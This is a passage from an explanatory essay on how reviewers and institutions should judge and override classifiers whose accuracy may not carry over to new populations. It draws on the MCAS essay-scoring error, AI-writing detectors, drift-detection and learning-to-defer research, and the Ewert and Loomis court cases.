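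*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports a preregistered experiment in which overriding the AI was more than twice as likely to introduce an error as to correct one. When people saw both explanations and a separate recommendation for each kind of data the AI used, the share of cases in which they relied on the AI appropriately rose from 61.8% to 66.9%. But this came from following correct advice more often, and people became no better at distinguishing it from wrong advice. An interface that only makes people follow the AI more will help where the AI is usually right and could do harm where it is usually wrong.

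### The essays that scored zero

In 2025, a teacher's rereading exposed an error in the automated scoring of essays on MCAS, Massachusetts's annual school tests. According to the state education department's *Massachusetts Comprehensive Assessment System* (DESE, 2025), a computer gives the first score in grades 3 to 8, and trained people rescore 10% of those essays. In grade 10, a computer and a person each score every essay.

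In mid-July, a teacher in Lowell thought some of her students' preliminary results were wrong and rescored three essays herself, according to *More than 1,000 MCAS essays scored incorrectly due to AI mishap*, a Boston.com article. Two were off by one and two points, but the third had received 0 out of 7, and she gave it a 6. The state's contractor, Cognia, then investigated, rescored the affected essays and re-examined random batches of others. It had fixed the problem by early August. The department blamed a temporary technical issue, which had affected about 1,400 of 750,000 essays in 145 districts.

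Those 1,400 essays were fewer than 0.2% of the total. If people had rescored a random 10% of all the essays, about 140 of the 75,000 they read would have had faulty scores. Errors that rare would hardly change the overall rate of agreement between computer and human scorers, so a routine check of that rate can miss them, even if individual scorers notice something odd about a few essays. The teacher, by contrast, was looking at a handful of essays by students she knew, and one result was plainly absurd.

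If every error had been only one or two points, she would have had much less evidence of a fault, because two careful human markers often differ by that much. The case shows that reviewers can catch an obvious malfunction, but it is much weaker evidence that they would catch a grader that regularly takes a point off second-language writers, which could affect far more students.

The case also shows that one override can lead to many corrections. The teacher reported what she had found to people who could investigate the grader, and the contractor then rescored the affected essays across the state. If she had only been able to change one student's score, the others might have remained wrong. She could report the problem because the department sent preliminary results to districts each year and gave them time to report discrepancies.

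Scoring errors do not always come from the computer. The Texas Tribune reported that when Texas corrected state test results in eleven school districts, a spokesman for the state's education agency said the automated scoring engine had graded none of the changed answers.

### What lets a reviewer notice a failure

The Allegheny call workers and the Lowell teacher both had access to the material behind the score: the workers heard the calls and could search the county's records, and the teacher could read the essays. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) found something similar among people who used ChatGPT to answer factual questions. They were less likely to rely on its wrong answers when it gave sources that contained helpful information.

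Access to evidence isn't enough if the reviewer uses the same evidence in the same way as the classifier. A teacher who rereads a flagged essay has only the text the classifier already processed. A saved history of the student's drafts is more useful because it doesn't depend on writing style.

The Allegheny tool also gave workers only a score, without showing its inputs or explaining the result. De-Arteaga and colleagues are unsure whether this helped. If the screen had shown a zero where a worker knew of four previous reports, the worker might have discovered the fault. But workers who saw the inputs listed might also have decided that they didn't need to check the records themselves.

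An absurd result is another useful sign, but people struggle to tell an absurd pattern from a surprising one. In a pilot study by Liu and colleagues, the model treated a violent offence as a sign that a defendant would comply with the terms of release. One participant thought this must be backwards, but the researchers suggest it could be right, perhaps because people facing serious consequences take more care. Participants in Kim and colleagues' study treated contradictions within an explanation as a warning sign, which is safer, since contradictory statements can't both be true.

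Many failures in a new population don't look absurd. A false flag on a second-language writer's essay, for example, looks just like a correct one. To discover that such flags are often wrong, a teacher needs to learn who wrote the essays, and she seldom does.

*Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited* (Lu and Yin, 2021) found that, without feedback on a model's performance, people judged it by how often it agreed with them on cases where they felt confident. *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* (Yin, Vaughan and Wallach, 2019) showed that people's trust depends on both a model's stated accuracy and the accuracy they observe. In an untested population, the teacher sees little of the classifier's actual accuracy, so the figure from the first university may influence her more than it should.

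### When the reviewer has the same blind spot

Reviewers can judge a classifier reasonably well by how often it agrees with them if their own confident judgments are usually right, but this method fails badly when they and the classifier make the same mistake. A teacher who has only taught native speakers may be confident that plain, formulaic prose comes from a machine. At the college, the classifier would keep agreeing with her, and each shared error would increase her trust in it.

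Most research on overrides also misses errors that the person and the AI share. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out that when a person's first answer matches the AI's, nobody can tell whether the person relied on the AI or would have given that answer anyway. Studies of reliance therefore concentrate on disagreements. If a college reviewed only the essays on which its teachers disputed the classifier, it would never examine the cases of students whom both had wrongly accused.

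When the same features mislead both the reviewer and the classifier, the overrides the reviewer still makes are also less useful. The teacher who clears students whose flagged essays "sound like them" did well at the college with plainer writers because she had that impression twice as often with wrongly flagged essays as with rightly flagged ones. If plain prose misleads her as it misleads the classifier, she could have the impression equally often with both. Machines would then have written 47% of the essays she clears instead of 31%, and she would do no better than if she picked flagged essays at random.

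Reviewers can override a classifier by applying a cruder version of its own reasoning. In Liu and colleagues' pilot study, some participants learned from the model that a previous failure to appear in court was a bad sign, then relied on that fact so heavily that they overruled the model whenever its other inputs outweighed it.

This makes it uncertain how long the Allegheny workers' success would last. Many of them had learned to judge reports from the calls and the records before the tool existed. Fogliato and colleagues ask whether workers who started after it was introduced would do as well. They suggest the county might have to train new staff to use other sources, to keep them from relying too heavily on the score.

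Reviewers' explanations are a poor guide to whether they have spotted a real failure. Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues studied transcripts of caseworkers' discussions in Douglas County, Colorado, in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (2026). The caseworkers paid attention to very high and very low scores but disregarded middling ones. When they disagreed with a score, they said the algorithm gave too much weight to a family's history and lacked context. That may often be true, but a caseworker can say it about any family, including one whose score is right. The Lowell teacher's complaint was more informative because it identified an essay and a score that anyone could check.

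## Checking the classifier locally and deciding whom to follow

A college that doubts its essay classifier can start checking it without knowing who wrote any of the essays. Several tests use only the students' essays and the classifier's scores, which the college already has. These tests can show that the essays or scores differ from those in the original validation. To learn whether the classifier still works, the college also needs some essays whose authorship is known.

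### Checks that need no labels

One approach is to test whether the new inputs differ from the old ones. *Failing Loudly* (2018) includes a method that trains a second program to guess which population a case comes from. For the college, it would work like this:

1. Collect 800 essays from the first university and 800 from the college, without asking who wrote them.
2. Use half of each set to train the program to tell the two institutions' essays apart.
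3. Run the program on the other 800 essays.
4. Count its correct guesses. If the two sets were alike, it would be right about half the time, so a result of 54% or more would be hard to put down to chance.

This test picks up any difference, including irrelevant ones. The program might succeed only because the college's students mention a different town.

The college could also compare the share of cases the classifier flags with the share at the first university. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (2018) proves, under mild assumptions, that when only the base rate can change, the share of cases given each label changes if and only if the base rate does. In *SHIFT-JEV*, Saeed, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tried a test of this kind on small language models that choose an answer from a fixed list. It caught 95% to 99% of the base-rate changes that tests of the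 models' confidence or of the texts had missed. But if the classifier flags 38% of cases at the college and 22% at the first university, the test can't show whether more students are cheating or the classifier is making more false flags.

Other checks are meant to identify the individual cases a classifier is likely to get wrong. Saeed and colleagues found that how much a case differs from the source data was almost useless for this when used alone, with AUCs of 0.54 and 0.50 for telling two models' errors from their correct answers. Some unfamiliar questions were easy, and the models gave confident wrong answers to some that resembled familiar ones.

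The classifier's own confidence can be more informative. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) uses it to estimate accuracy across a whole population. The essay classifier mislabelled 6% of essays at the first university, so the college would find the confidence level that 6% of that university's essays fell below. It would then count how many of its own essays fall below the same level. If 15% do, the estimated error rate is 15%. On a range of image and text benchmarks, this method's estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods. It works only if the classifier becomes less confident when it becomes less accurate. If the classifier is just as confident about plain prose at the college as it was at the first university, but wrong more often, the method will underestimate its error rate.

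A developer could instead train a program to recognise exceptions, but such a program can also become less accurate in a new population. In *The Confidence Gate Theorem*, Doku (2026) built a model to predict people's film ratings, treated the largest 5% of its errors as exceptions, and trained a second model to recognise them. The second model's AUC was 0.711 on the ratings used for training but 0.624 on later ones, and it fell by a similar amount with unfamiliar users and unfamiliar films. Errors as large as the original exceptions also became more common, rising from 5% of the original ratings to 14% of the later ones. Some of the fall in AUC may not be due to the shift, because models usually do worse on new data than on their training data. Still, a college that used such a program to decide which essays a teacher should read would have to test it locally as well.

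### What unlabelled data cannot show

None of these checks can detect a pure concept shift, in which the inputs stay the same but their relation to the truth changes. Half of the essays at the college with plainer writers are in plain prose, and machines wrote 150 of those 500, or 30%. If machines had written 350 of them, or 70%, the college could still have exactly the same essays, with the same scores and confidence levels, so it could not distinguish the two cases by analyzing the essays.

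Garg and colleagues prove that nobody can work out a classifier's accuracy on a target population without an assumption about the shift, even with perfect knowledge of the labelled source population and unlimited unlabelled cases from the target. In one of their examples, correcting for a covariate shift and correcting for a base-rate shift give different error rates from the same data, and nobody can tell which is right without knowing more about the population.

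*When to Trust a PFN* (2026) shows how far accuracy can fall without a drift detector registering the change. Its experiment swapped the correct labels around and left the inputs unchanged. Accuracy fell by 52 to 98 percentage points, yet on nine of ten datasets the drift detector's AUC stayed within 0.03 of its value with no shift. The test was deliberately extreme, and real populations seldom differ in their labels alone. Second-language writers' essays look different from native speakers', so a drift test at the college would probably raise an alarm, but it would not show whether the difference makes the classifier less accurate.

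Many detectable differences don't matter. Zheng and colleagues simulated a shop that divides its shelf space between clothing, footwear and accessories. When they changed which clothes customers wanted but kept each category's share of demand the same, the best division of the shelves didn't change. At the strongest setting, a general test for change still raised an alarm in every run, while their own test, which checks whether a better decision has become available, did so in 6% of runs. When the change did matter, the two tests detected it at similar rates, 68% and 66%.

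They also applied their test to Atlanta's police zones, which the city drew in 2011 and replaced in 2019. A general test signalled a change at every check. Their test first signalled one in June 2016, before the sharp rise in uneven workloads that other researchers measured in 2017. A planner relying on the general test could not have known from it when to act.

The college can't simply copy this method, because it can't count its false flags without learning who wrote the essays. Atlanta's recorded incidents were enough to calculate how unevenly the zones shared the work. For classifiers, *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) proposes tracking disagreement between models to separate harmful shifts from harmless ones. But Garg and colleagues proved that any such method has to assume something about the shift. An alarm from an unlabelled check is therefore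 a reason to collect labels, and the lack of an alarm is only weak reassurance.

### Comparing the two on labelled cases

A local check meant to decide whom to follow should measure the reviewer's accuracy as well as the classifier's. The reviewer should judge each case before seeing the classifier's answer, or the comparison will partly measure the classifier's influence on the reviewer. The cases should be a random sample. If the college checked only the flags that students had appealed, it would probably find a much higher share of false flags than a random sample would show.

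Suppose the college draws 400 essays at random, and a teacher and the classifier disagree on 40 of them. The college then finds out who wrote those 40, and the teacher was right about 27, or 67.5%. Following the classifier would produce 27 errors and following the teacher would produce 13, so overriding the classifier would mean 14 fewer errors in 400 essays, a gain of 3.5 percentage points in accuracy. Grove and Meehl's formula for disagreement cases, with its sign reversed, gives the same result: 0.10 × (2 × 0.675 − 1) = 0.035.

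Wilson's method, which suits small samples, gives a 95% interval of about 52% to 80% for the teacher's 68%. If the disagreement rate is 10%, the gain could be from 0.4 to 6 percentage points. The teacher is probably better than the classifier, but perhaps only slightly.

With fewer disagreements, the same success rate would be much weaker evidence. If the teacher had been right in 8 of 12, the interval would run from about 39% to 86%, so she could be clearly worse than the classifier or far better. A reviewer who is right two-thirds of the time needs about 35 disagreements before the interval excludes 50%. One who is right 55% of the time needs nearly 400, which at this rate of disagreement means almost 4,000 essays, but choosing wrongly between that reviewer and the classifier would lower accuracy by only one percentage point.

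The college can save effort by checking who wrote each of the 40 disputed essays and no others, but to catch errors that the teacher and the classifier share, it should also check some of the essays on which they agree. If 9 of 30 such essays were mislabeled, shared errors would be a much bigger problem than deciding which of the two to follow.

An average can also hide a bad result for one kind of case. In *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift*, Han, Qu and colleagues (2026) worked out how many labels it takes to avoid this. They studied classifiers that return every plausible label instead of a single one, and required the true label to be included at a set rate for each class separately. With two classes, a 90% target and 90% confidence, their method needs at least 36 labelled cases of each class before it can do better than always returning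 both labels. If machines wrote 2% of the essays, a college would have to check about 1,800 random essays to find 36 machine-written ones. Halving the margin of error takes about four times as many labels.

### Finding out the truth

The college may be unable to find out who wrote an ordinary essay, but it could ask 60 students to write essays under supervision, so that it knows who wrote them, and run the classifier on those. If the classifier flagged 15, the estimated rate of false flags would be 25%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 16% to 37%. That would be enough to show that the vendor's 5% rate did not hold for these essays.

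Supervised essays are less useful for estimating the exact rate at which the classifier wrongly flags ordinary coursework. Students may write more plainly when they have an hour and no dictionary, so the classifier might flag these essays more often than essays written at home. The college could reduce the difference by allowing more time and setting the usual kind of question. It could also generate essays by machine to estimate how many the classifier misses, but students who want to avoid detection may disguise theirs better than the staff do.

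The teachers can judge the same essays, as long as nobody tells them which are machine-written. Because the college chose the mix of human and machine writing, the results don't directly show how much overriding the classifier would help with ordinary coursework. To estimate that, the college has to measure the classifier's and each teacher's error rates separately on human and machine writing, then weight them by a plausible share of machine-written essays. A teacher who almost never accuses a student wrongly but misses many machine-written essays would look better at a college where few students use machines.

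A good result will also go out of date as students, assignments and language models change. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) proposes a way to keep checking with few true labels. A second model supplies provisional labels for many cases, and a small set of true labels corrects for its mistakes. The system raises an alarm only when the classifier's error rate has almost certainly risen by more than a tolerated amount. The method limits false alarms whatever kind of shift occurs, but it doesn't guarantee quick detection of every harmful shift, and someone must keep supplying true labels.

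### When one kind of error is worse

The gain of 3.5 points counts every error equally. A college that thinks a false accusation worse than a missed machine-written essay needs the threshold already used for exceptions, which comes from comparing expected costs. Let *a* be the cost of a false flag, *b* the cost of a miss, and *p* the probability that a machine wrote the essay. Acting on a flag costs *a* × (1 − *p*) on average and doing nothing costs *b* × *p*, so acting is better only if:

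*p* > *a* ÷ (*a* + *b*)

When *a* is four times *b*, this gives the familiar 80%. *p* has to be the probability at the college, because a score of 85% that was accurate at the first university may correspond to a much lower probability among plainer writers.

The same costs determine how often a reviewer has to be right, and the answer depends on the direction of the override. A teacher who clears a flagged student saves *a* if she is right and loses *b* if she is wrong, so she needs to be right more than *b* ÷ (*a* + *b*) of the time. If she accuses a student whom the classifier did not flag, she needs to be right more than *a* ÷ (*a* + *b*) of the time. Suppose the 40 disagreements divide like this:

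| Disagreement | Cases | Teacher right | Needed if errors are equally bad | Needed if a false accusation is four times as bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier flags, teacher would clear | 30 | 24 (80%) | 50% | 20% |
| Teacher would accuse, classifier does not flag | 10 | 3 (30%) | 50% | 80% |

The college should let this teacher override the classifier to clear students but not to accuse them. Even if a false accusation is no worse than a missed case, this rule is better than letting her do both, because it raises accuracy by 4.5 points instead of 3.5. Her ten accusations are too few to prove that she is worse than the classifier at spotting missed cases, since the interval for her 30% success rate runs from about 11% to 60%, but they are enough to show that her rate is below 80%.

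When one kind of error is much worse than the other, a small sample can therefore be enough to decide whom to follow. If a teacher who cleared flagged students had been right in 8 of 12 cases, the college still couldn't say whether she was more accurate than the classifier. But the lower end of her interval, 39%, is well above the 20% she needs if a false accusation is four times as bad as wrongly clearing a student. The college could let her keep clearing students while it collected more cases.

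### Letting the system choose cases for people

In selective prediction, an organisation can use the classifier's output only when its confidence is above a threshold and have a person review the other cases. Developers can use labelled cases to choose a threshold that keeps the error rate among the cases left to the classifier below a limit, such as 10%, with a stated level of statistical confidence.

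Such a guarantee requires the new cases to come from the same population as the labelled ones. Saeed and colleagues say that no such guarantee is possible for unseen shifts, so they measured how often the error rate exceeded the limit. They ran 27 tests on each of two models, covering nine changed settings. When the threshold was based on the model's probability for its most likely answer, the error rate exceeded 10% in 15 of 27 tests for the smaller model and 5 of 27 for the larger one. Using a score that also included other signs of uncertainty, such as the gap between the two most likely answers, reduced these counts to 5 and 3. On two difficult tasks, 30% to 60% of the smaller model's answers were wrong even among the 5% it was most confident about.

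A stricter limit didn't solve the problem. When Saeed and colleagues lowered it to 5%, their full method usually found no threshold it could certify, so it declined to answer almost everything. That is safe but leaves the work to people. Some loss of this kind is unavoidable because, as *Learning When to Stop* (2026) explains, a guarantee that covers every possible shift must either assume something about the data or let the system decline to act. One family of methods may reject the entire target population, which amounts to automatically suspending the classifier.

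Whether declining uncertain cases helps depends on why they are uncertain. In Doku's film data, the model's confidence reflected how many ratings it had for the user or the film. For new users, leaving out the least certain quarter of predictions reduced the typical error from 1.057 to 1.012 stars. For ratings from a later period, leaving out the least certain tenth helped slightly, but leaving out a quarter made the typical error larger than leaving out none. Confidence based on the amount of data is a good guide when data is scarce, but a poor one when data is plentiful and people's tastes have changed. In the later period, using disagreement among five versions of the model to choose which predictions to leave out worked better, reducing the typical error from 1.024 to 1.001 stars.

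Selective prediction ignores how good the reviewer is. Learning to defer takes this into account by comparing the two judges on each case. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, state the ideal rule:

defer if the probability that the person is right ≥ the probability of the classifier's likeliest answer

A classifier with 70% confidence in its answer should pass the case to a teacher who is right about 75% of similar cases, but not to one who is right about only 60%. To learn these figures, developers need past cases with both the true answer and the teacher's answer.

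A change of population can make both figures wrong. At the first university, machines wrote 75% of the plain essays, so a classifier that relied on plainness would give each one a 75% probability of being machine-written. If teachers there were right about 70% of plain essays, the system would keep these cases. At the college, machines wrote only 30% of the plain essays, but the system would still report 75% confidence and keep them. The teachers would not get the cases in which they were most likely to help. *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (2026) develops a method of this kind and lists distribution shift as a limitation that could noticeably reduce performance.

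People's accuracy also changes over time, even when the cases stay the same. Mou and colleagues cite a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, in which specificity was 83% early in the morning and 72% late in the morning. Their system tracks such changes using whether the person's recent answers were right. In a simulation based on the accuracy pattern of a real image labeller who got much worse over time, it raised overall accuracy from 90.4% to 93.7%. Replaying that labeller's actual answers gave a similar gain. But the system assumes that the classification task stays the same, so it addresses changes in the reviewer, such as tiredness, but not a move to a new population.

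The system also gets information about the reviewer only from the cases it defers. Mou and colleagues point out that a system that rarely defers can't detect when a reviewer has recovered, and they suggest deferring occasionally to check. A college could do the same by sending teachers a random sample of the essays the classifier would otherwise have handled alone. If the college also traced who wrote them, the sample would serve as a continuing local check on the classifier.

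### Meehl's confidence log

Meehl proposed recording reviewers' confidence and counting how often their hunches come true. An organisation can also use these records to decide when reviewers may override the formula, looking only at cases where they disagreed with it. If very confident reviewers were usually right in those cases, the organisation lets reviewers override the formula when they are that confident and follows the formula otherwise.

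The 40 disagreements at the college might give this log:

| Teacher's confidence | Disagreements | Teacher right | 95% interval | Effect of overriding on accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% or more | 14 | 13 (93%) | 69% to 99% | +3.0 points |
| 70% to 89% | 12 | 8 (67%) | 39% to 86% | +1.0 point |
| Below 70% | 14 | 6 (43%) | 21% to 67% | −0.5 points |

Under Meehl's proposal, the teacher could override the classifier only when she was at least 90% confident. This rule keeps most of the possible gain and removes nearly two-thirds of the overrides. Allowing overrides in the middle group too would have added another point, but 12 cases are too few to show that this would happen again.

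The log shows whether this reviewer's confidence predicts being right. Another teacher's top row might show 6 right out of 14, and she would then not be allowed to override the classifier at all.

The college should choose the confidence cut-offs before it looks at the results. If it tried many and kept the one that looked best, it would partly be selecting for luck, and the next term's results would probably be worse. It should also keep recording after it allows teachers to override the classifier. Once teachers know that writing "90%" lets them do so, some will write it more often, and the top row will include more weak hunches.

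A teacher's log from the first university wouldn't be enough to let her override the classifier at the college, where her hunches are untested. But it does show that she can tell her good judgments from her bad ones at the university, and most reviewers can't show that they can do this anywhere.

### Before any labels exist

For the first few weeks, the college must still judge essays without a local check or a log. It can start by estimating a plausible range for the accuracy of the classifier and of its teachers. In published tests, detectors' rates of false flags for second-language writers have run from almost none to well over half. If machines wrote 20% of the essays and the classifier catches 90% of those, flags would be right about 96% of the time with a false-flag rate of 1%, but only 27% of the time with a rate of 61%. Across much of the published range, flags would be right less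 than 80% of the time, so a college that requires 80% certainty before it accuses anyone can't accuse a student on a flag alone. It hasn't measured its teachers' accuracy either, so it can't accuse anyone on their impressions alone.

The college can still use the flag to start a ten-minute conversation about the student's drafts, which would harm an innocent student far less than a formal charge. If a miss is four times as bad as an unnecessary conversation, the threshold falls from 80% to 20%, and even the pessimistic estimate of 27% exceeds it. The conversation may also reveal who wrote the essay, which would give the college one of the labels it lacks. But teachers would have to make it a real inquiry, because treating every flagged student as guilty from the start would do almost as much harm as the charge.

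How long the college can wait for better evidence depends on which errors it can undo later. If it saves the essays, drafts and scores, it can reopen a suspicious case next term, but a student who has lost a scholarship may never get it back. Meanwhile, the college could run the classifier without showing teachers the scores, as Dutta and colleagues did when they hid sepsis scores from clinicians. The teachers would judge essays as usual, and by the end of term the college could compare their judgments with the classifier's results, each produced independently. Until then it would be relying on the teachers, so it should set a date for the comparison to keep the temporary arrangement from becoming permanent.

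A hospital with a sepsis model that has not been tested on its patients has less time to check it, because a patient treated too late may die. If an alert only brings a nurse to the bedside, responding takes little effort and is reversible, so the hospital can reasonably act on alerts before it has local results, at least while it has enough staff to answer them. But it should not let the absence of an alert delay treatment that a doctor would otherwise have given, since that error may be impossible to correct.

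Sometimes neither choice is reversible. An assessor in India deciding whether to release a prisoner can't give back the years if he detains a harmless man, or undo the crime if he releases a dangerous one. Postponing the decision keeps the prisoner inside, so it risks detaining a harmless man for longer. If he detains everyone he is unsure about, waiting won't produce the evidence he needs either. He has to act on whichever judgment, his own or the classifier's, has better support from similar populations, and record both his prediction and the score for each prisoner before release. The people he releases will then provide his first local evidence, though only about the kind of prisoner he was willing to release.

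## Who must prove that the classifier works

If the assessor in India keeps his records, he will have some local evidence in a few years. Until then, his prison service has to decide whether to use the VRAG. When nobody can prove that an untested classifier works or that it fails, the decision depends on who has the burden of proof.

An organisation can choose one of three defaults. It can use the classifier until somebody shows that it fails, suspend it until somebody shows that it works, or use it for a limited time during a local check.

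### Three defaults

The case for using the classifier until it is shown to fail assumes that some of its advantage over reviewers probably carries over to the new population, that nobody has shown the reviewers are better there, and that failures will come to light. The last assumption is the weakest. A wrongly accused student sees one flag, not the rate of false flags, and can't run a study. The vendor and the college could run one, but they have little reason to, because they can keep using the classifier without it.

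Suspending the classifier until it is shown to work gives the vendor a reason to test it. This default assumes that whatever decides the cases in the meantime will do less harm than the classifier might. The best objection is that the college would then rely on teachers' impressions, which may be just as untested on second-language writers. Suspension is easier to defend if the college can also stop making the decision, for instance by bringing no charges based on style alone, but a prison service has to keep deciding whom to release.

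Using the classifier for a limited time assumes that a local check is feasible, that errors made in the meantime are tolerable, and that somebody will enforce the deadline. But the people responsible for the check often want to keep the classifier. If they let the deadline pass, the college is back to using it until somebody else shows that it fails.

Some arithmetic shows how the stakes and the cost of testing affect the choice. Suppose that, for every 1,000 essays, the classifier would make 50 fewer errors than the teachers if it works at the college and 100 more if it doesn't. If *p* is the probability that it works, using it reduces errors on average only if:

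*p* > loss if it fails ÷ (gain if it works + loss if it fails)

Here that is 100 ÷ 150, or 67%. If *p* is 60%, using the classifier would add an average of 10 errors per 1,000 essays. A perfect check would let the college use the classifier only if it works, which would prevent an average of 0.6 × 50 = 30 errors per 1,000 essays compared with relying on the teachers. At 5,000 essays a year, the college would avoid 150 errors, which easily justifies a term's work. A tutor with 50 essays would avoid only one or two. Real checks are imperfect, so they would prevent somewhat fewer errors.

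This calculation treats all errors alike, no matter who they harm. The college saves staff time by using the classifier, while its students suffer the false accusations, so the college may be too willing to take the risk. A vendor with hundreds of customers can test its product on second-language writers far more cheaply than any student could. That is a good reason to make vendors pay for the evidence, but the college must still decide how to judge essays until it has that evidence.

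### *Ewert v. Canada*

Jeffrey Ewert first challenged the Canadian prison service's risk tools in 2000, and his case took 18 years. He is Métis, a member of one of Canada's Indigenous peoples, and is serving two life sentences for murder and attempted murder. He objected to five tools used to predict reoffending, including the VRAG, the Static-99 and a psychopathy checklist. According to the Supreme Court of Canada's *Ewert v. Canada* (2018), staff considered scores from some of these tools when they set his security level, refused him escorted absences and decided whether to recommend parole. Developers had built and tested the tools on mostly non-Indigenous people, and Ewert argued that no research confirmed that they worked for Indigenous prisoners.

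Matychuk recounts in *Eighteen Years of Inmate Litigation Culminates with Some Success* that the prison service dismissed one of Ewert's complaints in 2003 but told him it was reviewing its tools. In 2005 it dismissed another and said the review was still going on. Courts rejected his challenge in 2007 and 2008, partly because the review was unfinished. At a new trial in 2015, the judge found no evidence that the service had ever completed it. The 2007 judgment quotes an internal email in which one of the service's own employees predicted that Ewert would win and wrote that such measures inflated Indigenous prisoners' risk ratings. The service also generally avoided using a different risk scale on Indigenous prisoners because of possible cultural bias.

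Stephen Hart, a psychologist, testified for Ewert that the tools probably worked differently for Indigenous people, but he couldn't say whether the difference was tolerable or profound. The government's expert, Marnie Rice, testified that the tools were valid for Indigenous prisoners. The judge gave her evidence little weight, partly because she had not disclosed that she had helped create two of the tools. The judge had good reason to doubt the tools but no reliable measurement of their errors.

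The three courts that then heard the case required Ewert to prove different things, and their rulings roughly match the three defaults:

| Court | What Ewert had to show | Ruling | Closest default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal Court, 2015 | A reasonable challenge to the tools' reliability | The service must stop using the scores on Ewert, and later on other Indigenous prisoners, until a study confirms the tools | Suspend until shown to work |
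| Federal Court of Appeal, 2016 | That the tools give, or probably give, false results for Indigenous people | Ewert loses | Use until shown to fail |
| Supreme Court, 2018 | That the service did not take all reasonable steps to ensure accuracy | The service broke the law and must do research if it wants to keep using the tools | Use while a check is under way, but with no deadline |

Canadian law requires the service to "take all reasonable steps" to ensure that its information about offenders is as accurate as possible. The Supreme Court of Canada held, by seven to two, that this duty covers risk scores and that the service had breached it. The service had known about the concerns since 2000 but had done nothing to check these five tools, even though research would have been difficult but feasible.

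The government argued that the tools are useful because they are objective and so reduce bias in clinicians' judgments. Justice Wagner, writing for the majority, answered that if the scores are valuable because science can validate them, the service has all the more reason to make sure they are accurate. He added that a tool could also underestimate risk in a particular group, which would endanger the public.

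Ewert's claims under the Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms failed. To show that using the tools was arbitrary, he had to prove that their use had no rational connection to predicting risk, and Hart's evidence did not prove this. His equality claim required proof that the tools overestimated Indigenous prisoners' risk, but the trial had established only that the tools might be less accurate for these prisoners. The lack of research therefore helped him show that the service had neglected its duty, but left him unable to prove that the tools had harmed him.

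Matychuk points out that the 2016 ruling had left Ewert needing evidence that only the service could provide. Requiring the service to check its tools solved this problem. The majority still accepted that a prisoner may, in practice, have to show some reason to doubt the information, so not every possible doubt calls for a study.

Justices Rowe and Côté agreed with the majority about the Charter but thought the law required only accurate record-keeping. If Ewert scored in the 98th percentile on part of the psychopathy checklist and staff recorded the 89th, the service would have to correct the record, but the law would not require it to study the checklist. They thought prisoners should challenge the use of a bad tool through the service's grievance process and then judicial review. They also asked whether the service would have to test its tools separately on Métis and other Indigenous prisoners,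 on men and women, and on people who live on and off reserves, and how valid a tool would have to be to count as accurate.

These are good questions, because smaller groups provide fewer outcomes to learn from. A sensible limit would be to test a tool separately on a group only if there is a specific reason to expect errors there. To judge whether the tool is accurate enough, the service could check whether it does better than whatever would replace it. The majority did not make that comparison. Hart preferred a structured clinical assessment that took the scores into account, but the judgment cites no evidence of how well this worked for Indigenous prisoners. Since assessors' overrides have made predictions worse for Aboriginal offenders too, the trial judge's injunction might have replaced the tools with something less accurate.

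### What the prison service did next

The 2018 ruling set no deadline and left every past decision about prisoners in place. By mid-2024 the service had not responded to it publicly, and there was no validated tool developed for Indigenous prisoners. The service had, however, commissioned a review by Olver and colleagues, which covered 91 studies of 22 risk tools. Most of the tools met at least the minimum standard for predicting outcomes among Indigenous people, but most also predicted less accurately for them than for others.

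Neither less accurate prediction nor different ratings show that the tools overestimate Indigenous people's risk. The Correctional Service of Canada's *Indigenous Corrections Accountability Framework Annual Report 2023 to 2024* states that 61% of Indigenous offenders had a high rating on one risk index, compared with 47% of others. Some of that gap could reflect a real difference in reoffending. The latest figures in the Service's *Appearance before the Standing Committee on Public Safety and National Security* (2026) imply that about 16% of Indigenous offenders return to federal custody within five years of completing a sentence, compared with 11% of all offenders. But returns to custody also depend on whom the police arrest and the courts imprison. A better test of overestimation would compare how often Indigenous and other people with the same score reoffend.

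Staff at the Correctional Service of Canada use its Custody Rating Scale to help set a new prisoner's security level. The service's *Revalidation of the Custody Rating Scale for Indigenous Men Offenders* (2023) concluded that the scale still predicts for Indigenous men. But the scale wasn't one of Ewert's five tools, and the service was assessing its own product. Indigenous Watchdog describes a Globe and Mail report on a class action that alleges systemic bias in the scale.

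The Correctional Service of Canada published its *CSC Research Progress Overview* (2025) after the prison ombudsman, the Office of the Correctional Investigator, asked for better updates on this research. In its *2024-25 Departmental Results Report*, the ombudsman was still concerned that the service was placing Indigenous prisoners at too high a security level. In a 2026 briefing, the service says it sets security levels by combining "evidence-based assessment tools" with the professional judgment of staff.

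### A warning instead of a study

In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court also considered a tool, COMPAS, that no study had validated on people in Wisconsin. Eric Loomis had pleaded guilty to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The judge referred to his high COMPAS risk when sentencing him to six years in prison.

The court let judges keep using COMPAS but required a written warning in any presentence report that includes a score. The warning must mention the lack of a Wisconsin validation study, the secrecy of the tool's weights and doubts about how it classifies minority offenders. It must also say that the scores are based on group data and that COMPAS was not developed for sentencing.

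A warning is easy to issue but gives a judge little guidance. She learns that COMPAS may be less accurate in Wisconsin, but not how much less accurate, or whether its scores there are too high or too low. She could ignore the score, discount it by some arbitrary amount or ignore the warning. The warning also doesn't require anyone to produce the missing study. The court also ruled that judges may not use a score to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and must explain what other factors support the sentence. These rules are probably more useful than the warning, because a judge can follow them without knowing how accurate the tool is.

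### What European law asks of overseers

The European Union's AI Act places duties on the developers and users of "high-risk" systems, including many used in education and policing. Developers must build and test such a system with data that is sufficiently representative of the people it is intended for. They must state how accurate it is, including for specific groups where appropriate. They must design it so that the person overseeing it can understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, and disregard, override or reverse its output in any particular case.

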